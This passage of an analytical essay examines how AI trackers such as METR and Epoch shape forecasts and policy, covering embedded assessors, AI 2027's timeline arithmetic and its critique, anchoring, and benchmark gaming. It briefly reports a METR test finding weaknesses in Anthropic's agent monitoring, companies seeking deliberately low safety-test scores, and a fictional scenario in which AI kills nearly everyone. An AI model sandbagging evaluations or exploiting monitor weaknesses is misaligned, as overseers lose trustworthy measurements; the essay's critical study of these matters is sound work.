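| Who appoints them | The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency | Anthropic chose METR |
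| Who can remove them | The agency, but not the bank | Anthropic, since no law requires it to keep METR |
| Access to records | A legal right | In the acceleration assessment, Anthropic could decline requests |
| Publication | Examination reports are confidential | METR publishes, subject to redactions |
| After an adverse finding | The agency can order changes, fine the bank or remove executives | METR can publish the finding, and Anthropic decides what to do |

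The two kinds of assessor are alike mostly in being present every day, which teaches them how an institution works in a way that occasional visits can't easily do. But a bank can't dismiss an examiner for being difficult or ignore an order that follows a bad examination. Gyges's claim that bank regulators send people to prison is exaggerated, since they refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but Gyges is right that the comparison implies METR has authority it doesn't have.

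METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can publish a critical finding within weeks, while the public usually never sees a bank examination. Regulators with legal power also may not use it in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified serious problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

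The European Commission is the nearest equivalent of a bank regulator for AI companies because it has enforcement powers under the AI Act. METR provides technical assistance to the Commission's AI Office, but that doesn't give METR any of these powers.

### What changed after outside findings

There is no documented case of Anthropic or OpenAI canceling or delaying a release because of an embedded assessor's finding. Both companies reported in 2026 that they had slowed some reinforcement learning to improve safety. Cotra connects those decisions to a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, and doesn't credit an outside assessment. Anthropic's next flagship model, Claude Fable 5.2, was already in Epoch's rankings six days after METR published its November reports. A private warning could have delayed that model or another without the public knowing.

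Outside assessors' findings have changed AI companies' documents. METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research, and expected the company to revise the public version. OpenAI (2026) planned to use METR's and Redwood's work in its own technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Better documents are useful, especially if later decisions depend on them, but a company can improve its argument without changing what it does.

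There is one modest example of a changed safeguard. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a three-week test of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. The test uncovered several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. METR didn't think any of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee finished a similar exercise at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses.

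The November finding about the early warning threshold could have larger consequences, because Anthropic's policy ties safeguards to such thresholds. If Anthropic announced that it had crossed one and cited METR's assessment as a reason, that would be much stronger evidence of METR's influence than a revised report.

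## Forecasts built on tracker data in government and company strategy

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Within days, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, cited that estimate as the main reason it expected AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. Such a date often depends more on the assumptions used to derive it than on the data, and officials and executives may hear it without seeing the measurement behind it.

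### From a trend to a date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster chooses a measure, estimates how fast it is growing and decides what level would count as the event in question. If the growth rate stays constant, the rest is arithmetic:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current level)

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. To reach tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours, the horizon would have to grow 668-fold, or 9.4 doublings. METR's long-run trend was one doubling every seven months, and its later data for models released since 2023 gave about one every four months. The table also includes a much harder target.

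| Target at 80% reliability | Doublings needed | At 7 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 9.4 | 5.5 years (2030) | 3.1 years (2028) |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 9.5 years (2034) | 5.4 years (2030) |

Changing the doubling time from seven months to four brings the forecast date for the one-month target forward by more than two years. Choosing the harder target delays the forecast date by at least as much, and no measurement can show which target is right. An error in the starting value matters far less. If the true horizon in March 2025 was half the estimate, reaching either target would take only one more doubling.

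### The tracker figures in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company whose AI automates coding in early 2027, then improves itself until, about a year later, it far surpasses humans at every mental task. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China and its AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, a brief slowdown gives researchers time to make the AI safe.

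The story's supplements contain numerical forecasts. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder," meaning AI that can do all the coding that the company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

One of the models Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. It starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes and doubles it every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's doubling times of seven months for 2019 to 2025, 3.5 months for 2024 onward and 2.5 months for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough, but both got a median arrival date of 2027.

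The other model starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. It predicts when AI will match the best humans on them, then adds time for the ways real jobs are harder than a benchmark. Lifland's median estimates include 18 months for longer tasks, six for working without feedback and three for handling large codebases. With smaller items included, the total is about 43 months at the 2024 rate of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the same RE-Bench forecast, but their estimates of the added time total 75 months. Their median forecast was 2032, compared with Lifland's 2028.

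In 2025, the scenario's forecast of progress after coding automation cited Epoch's work. Epoch's data has a larger part in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 model, which measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Capability in the model starts at 161 and initially rises by 15 points a year.

METR's trend supported the year in the title of *AI 2027* but didn't determine it, though readers could easily assume it did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the project, already had 2027 as his median for human-level AI when the team began writing in early 2024. The team had nearly finished by the time METR published its paper in March 2025. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said that the timelines forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning, and that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work.

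The title of AI 2027 caused another misunderstanding. In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note saying that 2027 had been its forecasters' most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028, and Lifland's for a superhuman coder was 2030.

### The vice president's response

Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported more cautiously that he "appeared to reference" it in a May 2025 interview. There, he discussed whether the United States might pause AI development and worried that China wouldn't do the same.

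The scenario got the vice president's attention within weeks, which few policy documents do, and some of its supporters were encouraged that he treated a pause as conceivable at all. But his concern about China was already common in Washington, and nobody has linked any of his decisions to the scenario. Officials could also draw opposite lessons from it. The race with China leads to disaster in one ending, which could persuade them to slow down, but China also steals the American company's model, which could equally persuade them to race harder and guard the models better.

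### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, published a long critique of the timelines forecast. The main target was an assumption to which Lifland gave 45% probability and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes about four, and an endless series of them takes a finite time:

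4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. Even a model that could handle only a nanosecond of work in March 2025 would reach any target by that date. The choice of target hardly matters either. If every doubling took 4.5 months, going from the one-month target to the ten-year target would take 31 months, but with shrinking doublings it takes less than nine. This helps explain how Lifland and Jurkovic could disagree about the target by a factor of 80 and still get the same median.

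Lifland and Jurkovic expected growth to accelerate because METR's recent data showed faster doubling, and because a person who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-month one. Titotal replied that AI learns from examples, which are much scarcer for long projects than for short ones. A recent speedup would also fit many other curves, or a single jump followed by the old trend. Nothing in the data supported the assumption that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and the original model included no uncertainty in that number.

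Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for the errors and agreed that a graph they had circulated didn't represent the model's typical output. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that a forecaster has to estimate important factors even without data, and that their model was the least bad one available. On AXRP, Lifland accepted some of the objections to the model but almost none of the objections to the value of the exercise. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, an outside commentary, also argued that titotal sometimes went too far in demanding that every curve match past data.

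Titotal was right about the curve, because measuring the starting point or target does little to support a result that barely depends on either. The reply to titotal is a fair defense of using judgment, but it means the forecast is mainly the opinion of informed people, and METR's data constrains that opinion less than the detailed modeling suggests.

Lifland had already lengthened his estimates in May 2025 because of other feedback. The time horizon model's median moved from 2027 to 2029, and the RE-Bench model's median moved from 2028 to 2030.

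### How the dates have moved since

The team now forecasts several milestones, which makes its dates hard to compare. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is the equivalent for research. The team defines human-level AI as AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all mental work.

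| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Human-level AI | 2028 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Human-level AI | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

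Kokotajlo's dates moved later during the year after publication. In the spring of 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the first shift back to earlier dates.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) began to rely less on the time horizon in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreement over how fast the trend accelerates can lead to vastly different dates. They now preferred "coding uplift," the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates put uplift at 2 at the time, with the amount above 1 doubling every five months, and put an automated coder at an uplift of 20.

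With those values, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. The date moves to the spring of 2029 if uplift starts at 1.2, the top of the range that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* attributes to METR's trial with developers. It moves to the autumn of 2027 if uplift starts at 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an internal survey. So uplift has a clearer target than the time horizon, but its current value is much harder to measure.

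The team also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him about the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the parameters for all three himself. (He and his colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views.)

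METR's report on Anthropic had a larger effect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and put the chance of human-level AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

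They tried several simple extrapolations, including one of Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI had automated. Most gave dates between July and December 2027, and one gave mid-2028. They also reran their full model and kept only the simulations in which AI had produced a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations was February 2027, but it was later when they also required a small speedup in May.

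A result this unlikely under a model can mean that the model was wrong, the measurement was wrong, or some of both. The forecasters mostly looked for faults in the model. But METR had said that an overall speedup of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. If AI's 80% share is applied to the logarithm of the overall speedup, METR's central estimate of 2 gives a speedup from AI of 1.7, while 1.3 gives about 1.2 and 3 gives about 2.4. A speedup of 1.2 would hardly justify such a large revision. The forecasters can't check which figure is closest because of Anthropic's redactions.

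### Proposals to slow down

By then the AI Futures Project was also recommending policy. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which an international agreement delays AI far smarter than humans until 2040. In that future, companies make all their AI research public, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) proposes steps that the United States could take alone. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving the most capable models. Another would require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The government would measure whether capabilities were still rising too fast, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index and some private benchmarks, and adjust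 the shares.

They also suggested that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Their preferred long-term system would have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and enforce a maximum. Their example is a 1% monthly risk of existential catastrophe, which would compound to 11% a year if a company stayed at the limit.

Under these proposals, a tracker's index would help determine how much research a company may do, whereas the EU and state laws discussed earlier use compute thresholds. No government is known to have adopted any of the proposals. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for pacing AI development. The letter came too early to be a response to the August proposals. *AI 2040* was already out, but the timing alone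 doesn't show that it influenced anyone who signed. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

### Epoch's forecast for Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind commissioned a more conventional forecast from Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* (2025). The report extrapolated how much compute, electric power and data developers would need for training if progress continued at its recent pace until 2030. It looked for bottlenecks in each and concluded that developers could probably overcome them.

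The report then extrapolates what AI will be able to do in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. These forecasts are easier to check than a forecast of human-level AI, because researchers in those fields can compare them with their own work. They also rely less on the assumption that AI will speed up its own development, the most speculative part of *AI 2027*. But they depend on benchmarks continuing to reflect useful ability.

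Companies may also choose not to pay for larger training runs, even if no physical barrier prevents them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. They were very uncertain because companies disclose so little. If they were right, the largest runs had grown little in a year without reaching any of the limits Epoch examined, perhaps because companies found better uses for their compute.

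Such a forecast is useful to a developer that has to order chips and electricity years in advance. DeepMind paid for the analysis but hasn't named an investment or research decision that the report changed.

### Energy and economics

Epoch's compute data also interests power grid planners. In 2025, the energy research organization EPRI commissioned Epoch to study the power demand of AI training, and Epoch took part in the first meeting of the British government's AI Energy Council. Epoch also lists the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI*, published that April, among the publications that cited it.

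In its main projection, the agency expected the world's data centers to more than double their electricity use by 2030, to around 945 terawatt-hours. Epoch's figures for training compute can inform a projection like this only indirectly. If compute grows fourfold in a year and new chips do 40% more operations with the same energy, training needs only about 2.9 times as much energy. The agency also had to estimate the electricity data centers use for everything besides training AI. The citation therefore doesn't show that Epoch's trends determined the total.

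*The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, the October 2025 Federal Reserve note that cites Epoch, is even less directly connected to a decision. Such notes are the work of Federal Reserve staff and don't set policy. Epoch's data on computing clusters is a natural source for comparing where countries stand, but those comparisons contain no recommendations for a central bank.

Epoch AI has built an economic model called GATE, in which investment in AI automates more work, which raises output and pays for more investment. In some versions, more than a fifth of the economy's yearly output goes back into AI. Epoch says the model still needs calibrating with real data, so for now it is more useful for exploring how such growth could happen than for predicting when it will.

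### Government strategies and the International AI Safety Report

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 by a panel led by Yoshua Bengio with the backing of 30 countries, included a prominent forecast that, if recent trends continued, developers would train some models with about 100 times the compute of 2023's largest by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times by 2030. Epoch's growth rate of four times a year gives similar multiples of 64 and about 16,000. The forecast supports the report's warning that capabilities could advance quickly, but the report deliberately recommends no particular policy.

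Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, from the same month, recommended that the government expand public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would increase about a thousandfold over that period. The plan may well have taken this trend into account, but its target can't be an extrapolation of it. Budgets and existing facilities are more likely to explain the twentyfold figure.

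METR's 2025 submission to the US government connected a forecast, an extrapolation of the time horizon, more directly to a recommendation, but there METR was making the argument from its own tracking data. The clearest examples of forecasts that lead straight to policy proposals come from METR and the AI Futures Project, both of which want governments to act.

### How the forecasts have scored

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade it. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on measurable quantities during 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

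| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The coding benchmark was the clearest miss. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, so models made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Participants in the separate AI 2025 forecasting survey also predicted too high a score, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%. Their forecast for the AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual figure. Benchmark scores rose more slowly than both forecasts predicted, while revenue grew faster.

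The overall grade depends on how the results are combined. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories raises it from about 65% to 75%, and taking their median raises it to 84%. By August 2026, the estimated pace was 70% to 90%, partly because newer data had come in and partly because some old predictions had been dropped, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

The accuracy of the forecast for METR's time horizon depends on which version is used. In 2025, the time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the team had shared, which contained an error. The model's near-term forecast was therefore good, although the assumption titotal criticized matters much more for later years. Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 time horizon forecast, by contrast, turned out to be too conservative.

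The August review was mixed on events that are harder to quantify. The scenario had correctly predicted that coding automation would be the main development of early 2026. But it had also predicted that China would merge its leading AI projects into a national effort in the middle of the year, which hadn't happened, and a survey used to track public attention to AI showed no increase.

By November, the team calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. So the forecast can be behind schedule on most measures but ahead on the one its authors care about most. That calculation also depends on METR's estimate, whereas anyone can look up a benchmark score or a company's valuation.

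The claim that AI will go from automating coding to far surpassing humans in about a year can't be scored until AI has automated coding, so none of these results tests it. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be easier to check, but it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If governments or companies slowed it, as the authors advise, the forecast could never be scored.

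## What happens when many decisions rest on a few sources

An official who wants a second opinion on one of the AI Futures Project's forecasts might turn to Stanford's AI Index, a think tank's briefing or a study of compute thresholds, but much of the data in all three probably comes from Epoch. When many readers depend on a few sources, three things can go wrong. People can stay too close to a familiar number after better evidence appears, which psychologists call anchoring. An error in one source can spread to several reports, which then seem to confirm one another. Once a measure affects reputations or legal duties, companies can change their behavior to get a better result on it.

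### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They spun the wheel and asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, then asked them to estimate the exact percentage. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

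Another of their experiments is closer to forecasting. Two groups had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, and the correct answer is 40,320. People apparently worked out the first few steps and adjusted from there, but by far too little.

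Professional training doesn't remove the effect. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals threw loaded dice before recommending a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who threw a 3 recommended about five months on average, and those who threw a 9 recommended about eight.

All of these experiments tested individuals, and the numbers from the wheel and the dice were irrelevant to the question. A tracker's estimate is relevant to an institution's decision, so relying on it is usually sensible. The institution's staff also have weeks to check the estimate, and lobbyists will propose other numbers. Anchoring becomes a problem when an institution gets better evidence but revises its estimate too little, and none of the experiments tested that.

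The 10^26 threshold may be an example of many decisions resting on one source. An American executive order introduced it in 2023, and an export rule and several state laws used it afterward, even as larger models came out. But lawmakers had other reasons to copy it. A single threshold makes it easier for a developer to comply with several laws, and changing the number can mean reopening a political agreement. The repeated use of the number therefore doesn't show why lawmakers copied it.

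The European negotiations are some evidence against strong anchoring, because the threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 within nine days. But Bas's proposal of 10^24 was also a power of ten, so a preference for round numbers may have narrowed the choice more than any particular estimate did.

### Who supplies whom

The main dependencies run through organizations with separate names, staff and publications, so readers can easily miss them.

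| User | What it takes | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Counts of notable models, compute estimates | Epoch |
| AI Futures Project | Pace of software progress, scores on the capabilities index | Epoch |
| AI Futures Project | Time horizons, estimate of Anthropic's research speed | METR |
| Kumar and Manning | Database of models | Epoch |
| Kumar and Manning | Projected growth of computing capacity | The compute forecast for *AI 2027* |
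| Anthropic | Code and most of the models in its version of the capabilities index | Epoch |
| Coefficient Giving | Parameter values for its timelines analysis | Epoch |
| Epoch | Money to develop a software benchmark | METR |
| Epoch | Grants | Coefficient Giving |

Some of these relationships are circular. Coefficient Giving funds Epoch and uses Epoch's estimates to think about where to direct its AI grants. Even if the funding doesn't affect the estimates, Coefficient Giving's use of them isn't an outside check on them. METR and Epoch are also less separate than they look, because METR paid for a benchmark that the two are building together.

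Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, and its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* calls the Index "an independent source of insights." United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* also describes it as independent. That is fair in that no AI company publishes the Index, but its figures on models and training compute depend on Epoch.

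Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) names Epoch under each of the relevant charts and warns that Epoch's database is "not a census." The report found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, with declines in every major region. It counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, but the previous edition had counted only 40 and 15 for 2024. Epoch must since have added more than ten American models and more than fifteen Chinese ones to its 2024 count, or the 2025 figures would be increases.

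The worldwide decline in the new edition is small, from 98 models to 95 in the chart that sorts them by type of access. Stanford HAI took its data from Epoch on February 12, 2026, six weeks after 2025 ended. If Epoch adds as many late entries for 2025 as it did for 2024, the decline will become a rise. Stanford HAI mentions in a footnote that counts can change between editions, but not that this could reverse the trend. Kumar and Manning avoided this problem by leaving out the most recent year when they fitted their model.

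### Why agreement can be weak confirmation

Suppose that n reports estimate the same quantity, each with errors of about the same size. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two reports. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if every report makes the same error. Averaging the n reports is then only as good as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

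Five reports whose errors correlate at 0.8 count as about 1.19 independent reports (5 ÷ 4.2). A sixth such report would raise that number only to 1.20, and adding more could never raise it above 1.25. A sixth report with unrelated errors would instead raise it to about 2.2, if the analyst weighted it properly.

If each report could be wrong by a factor of 3, averaging five independent reports would reduce the margin of error to a factor of about 1.6. If the reports' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the margin would still be a factor of about 2.7.

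The 0.8 is an example, since nobody has measured how closely the errors of AI reports are correlated. For a chart that the AI Index takes directly from Epoch, the correlation is 1. It is lower for the AI Futures Project's forecasts because the forecasters add their own assumptions. Those assumptions make the forecasts more independent of Epoch but not necessarily more accurate, since they can be wrong too.

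Some agreement among think tanks probably comes from their reliance on the same source. In Epoch AI's survey for its 2025 impact report, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote that Epoch was among the organizations he cited most. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress called it probably the single organization he cited most, and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security said its analysis had helped him describe trends in his reports. An official who heard about the same Epoch finding from all three could think that each group had reached it independently.

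METR fixed a mistake in the statistical model behind its time horizons, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and those of older ones by less (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Every forecast that had started from the uncorrected values was therefore too high, and comparing those forecasts with one another couldn't have revealed the mistake because they all shared it.

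This error did little harm. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, so it moves a forecast by less than six weeks if the horizon doubles every four months. But METR warns that its results are becoming more sensitive to choices of this kind as models master its tasks, so a similar mistake could matter more later.

### How a revised figure spreads

The first version of Epoch's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the supply of text written by people, and forecast that AI developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Epoch's June 2024 revision forecast that they would exhaust public text between 2026 and 2032. The date is later partly because new techniques get more out of the same data. The revision estimates the usable supply at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

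The AI Index had repeated the original forecast in April 2024, giving 2024 as the date by which high-quality text could run out. The next edition replaced it in April 2025, so the old date stayed in the latest available edition for ten months after Epoch revised it. Officials use the Index, though it isn't a government publication, and its yearly schedule allows any error to last that long.

The correction was confusing too. In a passage that the blogger Durner quotes, the 2025 edition described the new projections as differing "slightly" from the old forecast of 2024. But the new range is two to eight years later and covers a broader category of text. Fortune (2024) gave the original date as 2026 instead. Both dates can be traced to the 2022 paper, whose central estimates for high-quality text were in 2024 and whose summary said "before 2026." (PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data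 could run out* contains the same sentences as the Fortune article, so two outlets giving the same date are really one source.)

The revised range has also lost some of its context as other writers have repeated it. In 2025 the AI Index presented it as an 80% confidence interval from Epoch. The 2026 edition still credits Epoch but gives no probability. Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter*, a commentary on that edition, attributes the range to "some projections."

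The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that advises governments, has relayed a similar warning. According to BABL AI's *OECD Maps Data Collection Mechanisms Driving AI Training*, an OECD paper reports experts' concern about a "data crunch" by the early 2030s. *Rethinking AI data*, a post on the OECD's AI site, cites the OECD for this warning. The experts may have had Epoch's range in mind or made a separate estimate. A reader who follows the citation from the post to the OECD could easily count one warning as two.

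A misquotation can spread even when the tracker tries to prevent it. After its trial found that AI tools slowed down experienced developers, METR (2025) wrote that it had considered emphasizing the slowdown less because it expected people to misread the result. METR thought the more reliable lesson was that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

Some people misread the follow-up in the opposite direction. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original trial and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both results could have been chance, since the confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that nonetheless presented the result as an 18% productivity boost. They used the larger figure, which came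 from the smaller group, and left out METR's warning that the data was unreliable.

The warning was justified, since 30% to 50% of the developers told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

### Doing Business and the law schools

Indicators in other fields show what can happen when those being measured care about the result. The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports, which began in 2003, compared how easy countries' regulations made it to start and run a company. From the 2006 edition, they also ranked the countries overall. Governments set targets for their rank. In 2012, for example, President Putin ordered officials to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018.

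The World Bank paused its Doing Business reports in August 2020 after finding irregularities in the data. Its review found improper changes affecting China in the 2018 edition and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. Corrected data moved China from 78th to 85th. In September 2021, outside investigators reported that bank leaders had pressured staff over China's ranking while the bank was asking its member countries for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, one of those leaders, rejected the findings about her. The bank then ended the series.

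In both cases, a small team produced a number that many others relied on, including some with a strong interest in the result. The main difference is that the World Bank belongs to the governments it was ranking, whereas AI companies don't own Epoch or METR, though some pay Epoch for work. Outsiders can also check Epoch's estimate for a particular model against its stated basis, which would make a quiet change easier to spot. The World Bank comparison fits METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic better, but METR told readers about the redactions, and nobody has shown that a company made it change a number.

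In *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder (2007) studied a more ordinary problem, which is that accurate published data can still mislead. They interviewed deans and other staff about U.S. News & World Report's rankings of American law schools. Schools had moved scholarship money toward applicants with high test scores. Some put students with lower scores into part-time programs, which the ranking formula didn't count at the time, and some temporarily hired their own graduates to raise their employment rates. The rankings also reinforced themselves, because the lawyers and academics who rated each school's reputation had often seen its previous rank.

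AI companies have similar opportunities, because a company can train a model on problems like those in a well-known benchmark, even without meaning to cheat. *How to game the METR plot* makes this argument about METR's time horizon. It reports that METR had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving, and that METR had made the tasks' topics public. Getting better at a few kinds of task could therefore have raised a model's horizon considerably. This shows that the measure was vulnerable, but not that any company took advantage of it.

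Companies could also keep a model under a compute threshold by using a larger model to teach it, because the European guidelines don't count the larger model's compute. If many did, a regulator who saw fewer new models above 10^25 FLOP couldn't conclude that capabilities had stopped growing.

The law-school comparison fails in two ways. First, a law school can rise in the rankings only if another falls, but all AI companies can raise their models' time horizons at the same time, and training for a test can give a model abilities that customers want. Second, a law school never wants a lower rank, but an AI company may want a high score for its advertising and a low one in a safety assessment, where a high score could bring further duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommended precautions against deliberately low scores for that reason. Gaming can therefore bias AI measurements in either direction,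 so correcting only for inflated scores wouldn't fix it.

### The case for common sources

Relying on a few trackers has advantages too. When researchers use the same public data and definitions, they can find one another's mistakes. ErnestScribbler, Nguyen and Fithian could reanalyze the time horizon because METR had published its results, and Tim H could criticize Epoch's treatment of perfect scores because Epoch had described its method.

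METR also published the data from both of its developer studies. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) used the later data to look for differences between tasks. Across all developers, tasks took about 6% less time with AI. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save them at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This supports METR's suspicion that the tasks some developers held back were the ones on which AI helped most. Because the data was public, the author could test that idea without running a new trial.

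If every agency counted training compute in its own way, their totals would differ more often, but the extra sources would not necessarily provide more information. Many of the differences would come from definitions, as with the Diffusion Rule and the European guidelines, which treat synthetic data differently.

The other main argument for the trackers is that companies' own claims are often the only alternative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives an example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had mastered most of the company's tests of whether it could work alone, so Anthropic based its conclusion about the model's ability to automate research mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. METR could compare that conclusion with its own time horizons for several Claude models and with results from MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. Those measurements have wide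 margins of error, but their errors are mostly unrelated to any errors in the opinions of Anthropic's staff.

Companies are also disclosing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers publish about their models, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University. Stanford HAI reports that developers didn't release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. This makes outside estimates more useful but also harder to verify.

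Open data makes it possible to find errors, but someone still has to check for them. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch AI that "all camps" in Washington trusted Epoch's work. That trust is an advantage for a source of shared facts, but it also means fewer people have a political reason to look for mistakes, since opponents in a debate usually do much of the checking.

### Other places to get the numbers

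A new source helps most if its errors are unrelated to those of existing sources. Government testers only partly meet this condition. The UK AI Security Institute runs its own experiments, so it produces new data. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measured progress in cybersecurity partly by how long human experts need for the tasks AI can complete, and found that this time was doubling about every eight months. METR had popularized this kind of measurement. The institute's results can therefore reveal a mistake in METR's data, but not necessarily a flaw in using human time to measure difficulty for AI.

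The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also runs its own tests of AI models. In 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The private benchmarks are the more valuable check because developers can't easily train for them and Epoch's index can't already include them. But outsiders can't inspect them, and the US government has a stake in how American models compare with Chinese ones.

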